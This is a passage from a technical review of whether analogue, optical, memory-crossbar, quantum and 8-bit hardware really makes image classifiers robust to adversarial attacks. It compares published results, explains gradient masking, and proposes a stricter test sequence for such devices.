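The follow-up paper, *ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021), replaced the final layers of nine publicly available robust networks with a module containing the optical processor. It tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of three gradient attacks and one random-search attack, Square. Accuracy under attack rose for all nine networks, usually without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

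Most of the gain in robustness again came from something other than the optics' effect on the decision boundary. In simulation, revealing the matrix to the attacker or training with backpropagation instead removed much of the gain against gradient attacks, while removing the binarisation made no difference. The gain against the Square attack appeared even when the team kept the original digital design and only retrained its final layer on ordinary images. Cappelli and colleagues call this result unexplained.

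They also considered an attacker who tries to recover $U$. In a simplified model where the attacker knows some columns of $U$ approximately, the defence weakens abruptly once those estimates are even roughly right. A leading recovery algorithm did not reach that accuracy in numerical experiments, because it finds a matrix that reproduces the camera's readings, which is not necessarily $U$.

This protection looks fragile. Shifting the phase of every entry in a row of $U$ by the same angle changes the row but none of the readings. The published attack used the recovered matrix only to replace the unknown one on the backward pass. An attacker could instead differentiate the whole recovered model. If that model reproduces the readings for every binary input, it also correctly predicts the effect of flipping any input bits, even if its row phases differ from those of $U$.

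An attacker who can use the processor may not need a recovery algorithm. The flip formula for optical classifiers implies that each reading depends only on contributions from single bits and pairs of bits, so displaying every pattern with one or two bits on would reveal all of these contributions. For 512 bits that takes 131,328 patterns, or about 22 minutes at 100 patterns a second, and each pattern gives readings for all 8,000 outputs at once. Camera noise and 8-bit readings would make such faint patterns hard to measure, so a real attacker would need to repeat measurements or use brighter patterns.

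### Memory crossbars and mismatch

Analogue memory arrays, or crossbars, compute weighted sums inaccurately because of resistance in their wires and devices. In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) simulated three designs whose outputs differed from the ideal by an average of 7%, 14% and 26%. In their model, the errors are not random but are fixed by the inputs and stored weights, so any protection must come from a mismatch between the attacker's model and the crossbar or from a changed decision boundary.

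The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the design with 26% error classified correctly. The last column shows the results for attacks made with a matching crossbar.

| Attack | Digital network | Crossbar, attacker uses a digital copy | Crossbar, attacker uses the same design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.44 | 88.34 | 88.34 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 19.64 | 54.98 | 28.84 |
| PGD, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 0.51 | 17.22 | 1.87 |
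| Transfer from substitutes, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | 18.91 | 30.35 | 1.27 |

When the attack ran its forward pass on the crossbar, the crossbar's advantage under the weaker PGD attack fell from 35 points to 9. Some of the remaining 9 points may still come from gradient masking, because the attack computed gradients as if the crossbar's arithmetic were perfect.

The transfer attack needed only the crossbar's output scores, which the attacker used to train three substitute networks. The attack left the crossbar far less accurate than the digital network. Roy and colleagues do not report the digital network's accuracy on the same examples, so the gap may be due to a more vulnerable crossbar or to better substitutes.

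Mismatch of any kind gives a similar benefit. Rounding the digital network's input to 4 bits gave 55.29% accuracy under the weaker PGD attack, almost the same as the crossbar's 54.98%.

With Square images made by querying the digital network, accuracy was 9.29% on that network and 71.18% on the crossbar. This gap is weak evidence that the crossbar is robust, because Square stops as soon as an image is misclassified, which leaves the image barely across the digital network's boundary. Almost any disturbance can push it back, and 4-bit rounding did so more often than the crossbar, giving 75.85% accuracy. Roy and colleagues instead conclude that the hardware provides robustness by changing the computation itself, since Square uses no gradients. When the attacker queried the matching crossbar, in a short test of 30 queries on the 14% design, accuracy was 66.60%, compared with 67.50% for the digital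 network.

A tester also needs the right device, because attacks made on a different device can be weaker than attacks made without any hardware. The most accurate crossbar kept 17.56% accuracy under PGD attacks made on a digital copy and 43.45% under attacks made on the design with 26% error.

In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested adversarially trained networks. The crossbar added 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy under PGD, but only when the attack was stronger than the one used in training. These networks also lost about twice as much clean accuracy on crossbars as ordinarily trained networks did. The attacker did not know about the hardware, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that full access to the device "significantly diminishes" the gain in the earlier study.

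### IBM's phase-change memory chip

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, moved from simulation to a real chip. IBM's chip uses phase-change memory devices, whose conductances slightly miss their intended values at programming and fluctuate afterwards. The team ran a small CIFAR-10 network on it and compared four versions:

| Version | Clean accuracy |
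|---|---|
| Original software network | 88.42% |
| Software network retrained with simulated noise | 87.80% |
| Simulated digital accelerator with 4-bit weights | 86.56% |
| Analogue chip | 84.31% |

The team used three attacks, PGD, Square and OnePixel, the last of which is an evolutionary search that changes only a few pixels. They generated the attacks on the chip using a detailed simulation of it, and repeated each evaluation ten times. Under all three attacks, the original network was the most vulnerable, followed by the retrained network, the digital accelerator and the chip. The study presents the success rates as curves, so its main result is this ranking rather than a single gain in percentage points.

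Retraining with noise accounts for part of the difference between the original network and the chip. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) also found a significant benefit from such training, even when the designers knew little in advance about the hardware's imperfections. The accelerator has the same noise training as the chip, so it is a fairer comparison than the original network.

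**The attack on the chip itself.** For 1,000 images, Lammie and colleagues ran PGD and OnePixel with the chip in the loop. The PGD version works as follows:

1. Run 2,000 known inputs through each memory array and estimate the weights that best explain the outputs.
2. Run the current image on the chip and record the input to every layer.
3. Put the estimated weights, recorded inputs and measured scores into a software copy of the network, and compute the gradient there.
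4. Update the image and return to step 2.

These attacks succeeded more often than attacks made on the simulation, so the mismatch between the simulation and the chip had made the chip look more robust than it was. They still succeeded less often than attacks made and run on the digital accelerator, so some of the chip's apparent robustness remained even when the attacker had full access.

It is unclear how much of that remainder reflects a more distant decision boundary, because the published procedure doesn't average over repeated runs, it computes the gradient as if the backward pass were ideal, and the chip's conductances drift during a slow attack.

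In simulations, Lammie and colleagues adjusted each noise source until it reduced clean accuracy by the same amount. They found that errors set once at programming protected the network as well as noise that changed during use, so randomness in each run is unlikely to fully explain the robustness. Noise added to an array's output gave more protection than noise in its weights.

*QShield* (2026) is a better example of how to separate these causes, although it concerns networks that combine classical and quantum layers. Its stricter test used 100-step attacks and transfer from non-random copies of the network, and averaged each image's result over 20 runs. These attacks narrowed the advantage over a conventional network to 2.7 points on MNIST, 3.6 on a set of medical images and 7.2 on CIFAR-10. Randomness explained the apparent resistance to query attacks but not to gradient attacks. Attacks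 using a margin loss were also much weaker than those using cross-entropy, the reverse of what Carlini and Wagner found on ordinary networks, so a test needs more than one objective.

### Copied models and quantised hardware

Small digital chips show the same masking without analogue noise. They often store weights and activations as 8-bit integers, and the rounding blocks gradients just as thresholding does. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) got around this by submitting 50,000 images, recording only the labels, and using them to train copies of the classifier as conventional networks. The copies agreed with the target on 82% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images. They then used PGD and FGSM to produce adversarial examples on the copies, with changes of up to 8/255.

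The table combines these results with those from attacks that an earlier study ran on the same models. Each figure is the percentage of CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly, and clean accuracy was between 84% and 89% throughout.

| Attack | What the attacker observes | 8-bit network | Full-precision network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | 87.5 | 24.7 |
| Square, $L_\infty$ | Scores | 82.3 | 6.1 |
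| Boundary | Labels | 6.5 | 7.7 |
| GeoDA | Labels | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| PGD on a copied model | Labels | 38.0 | 40.2 |

ZOO estimates a gradient from how tiny input changes affect the scores. It failed against the 8-bit network, presumably because rounding erased those changes. Testing only ZOO and Square would have made the 8-bit network look very robust.

The label-only attacks did not have equal budgets. The Boundary attack's largest pixel changes were 0.08 on the 8-bit network and 0.01 on the other, so the 8-bit network may have been somewhat harder to fool. The copied-model attack used the same limit on both and worked about equally well. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) states that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantised networks, but the difference here is only about two points.

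Transfer attacks are not always the strongest test. On the task of detecting whether a photograph contains a person, the better copied-model attack lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy only from 86.1% to 73.4%. A version of the Square attack lowered it to 64.6%, though with pixel changes about ten times as large.

### Why random noise is a weak test

Tolerance of random noise is much easier to achieve than adversarial robustness. Suppose a linear classifier has a margin of 2, each flip changes the margin by 0.1, and half of the possible flips lower it. An attacker needs 21 flips to fool it. If 21 flips are chosen at random, they fool it only if they all lower the margin, which happens less than once in two million tries. A noise test with 21 flips would therefore show 100% accuracy, even though an attacker always succeeds with the same number.

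*Restricted Modulation Freedom Enhances Noise Robustness in Coherent Diffractive Optical Networks* found that networks with on/off masks tolerated noise much better than networks with continuously adjustable ones. The paper's explanation is that the on/off masks let through 3.22 times as much noise but 8.64 times as much light from the digit, so the digit stood out more. This explanation depends on the noise being unrelated to the learned masks. An attacker deliberately chooses changes that are related to what the network has learned, so the explanation gives no reason to expect protection against attacks. The study did not test any adversarial attacks.

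The same gap appears when the hardware varies instead of the input. In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) simulated optical processors that solve physics problems. Each processor had 32 properties, such as alignment and focus, that could vary within a manufacturing tolerance. For 120 trained models, they compared the error on random devices with the error on the worst device they could find within tolerance.

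In all 120 models, the device found by search had a larger error than any of 1,000 random devices, by a factor of 1.06 to 2.71. A difference remained when random sampling was given as many trials as the search, and for four models tested further, none of 100,000 random devices had an error as large. For models trained on varied devices, 30 gradient steps were the most effective search on most tasks. When the team added new random manufacturing errors, the settings found by search still did worse than 200 random devices in 116 of the 120 models.

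These devices are not classifiers and nobody attacked their inputs, so the factors don't apply to adversarial examples, though the statistical point does. If 1,000 random trials produce no failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.4%, but this gives no bound on how bad the worst case is.

### The cost of attacking without gradients

Defenders can reply that real attackers have limited time and access, so denying them gradients is useful even if the decision boundary hasn't moved. Cappelli and colleagues calculate that recovering an optical matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs takes 72 minutes for a relative error of 32%, or 19 hours for an error of 8%. The owner could change the matrix regularly, for instance by changing the laser's wavelength, and retrain only the final classifier.

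Those times are for a much larger matrix than the one in the white-box tests. With 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, the time would be about 360 times shorter under the stated scaling, or around three minutes for 8% error, plus any fixed calibration time.

Lammie and colleagues argue that attacking their chip requires detailed measurements, and that the resulting images are specific to one chip, so an attacker could not target many devices at once. Their results weaken the second point, since images made using a general simulation also fooled the real chip, though less often.

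Estimating gradients on noisy hardware can take many circuit runs. *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) reports that a gradient requires two circuit evaluations per input value, each repeated many times. For a 784-pixel digit and 1,000 repeats, one gradient would take about 1.6 million runs. The team reduced the number of runs by changing only the small set of pixels with the largest gradients, which kept nearly all of the attack's effect.

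Copying a model can also be quick. Huckelberry and colleagues estimate that their 50,000 queries take half an hour on the fastest of three boards and 3.4 hours on the slowest. The attacker makes these queries once and can then generate any number of adversarial examples, whereas running the faster version of Square for 1,000 images would take 9.3 to 67.8 hours. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes gradient masking as an incomplete defence that should be combined with others. A defender who relies on it should report the protection in queries, hours and required access, because accuracy under a weak attack doesn't measure any of these.

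### A test sequence

None of the studies above carries out all of the following steps on a real device.

1. **Average over repeated runs.** Run unaltered images many times to measure the noise, then choose enough repeats to detect the effect of a typical flip. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Report the average share of correct answers.

2. **Attack the device and not only its model.** Give the attacker every parameter that the designers know or can measure. For binary inputs, a search like Yan and Lau's can take its gradients from the digital model and check each swap on the device. Mix in unaltered images, as Lammie and colleagues did, to detect drift, and refit the model if the device changes.

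3. **Add gradient-free and transfer attacks.** Include at least one attack that uses only labels, since rounding can defeat attacks that follow small changes in the scores. Train substitutes on the device's own outputs, and train at least one of them by the same method as the target. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.

4. **Raise the budget until accuracy collapses.** Plot accuracy against the number of flips. An attacker who may flip every pixel can turn any digit into any other, so accuracy should reach zero. If it levels off well above zero, the attack is faulty. These large budgets are only a check on the attack, because people will no longer read the original digit.

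5. **Compare with a digital network of equal clean accuracy.** *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics* (2026) proposes replacing an optical module with standard digital ones that perform equally well, in order to judge claims about speed and energy. The same replacement works for robustness. The digital network should have the same binarisation and noise training, and should face equally strong attacks.

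Suppose an optical classifier keeps 60% accuracy at ten flips when the attack uses only its digital model. Averaging and attacking the device itself lower this to 45%, and the additional attacks lower it to 41%. A matched digital network keeps 34% under the same attacks. These results support a 7-point gain from the optics, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11 points if each classifier is tested on 1,000 images.
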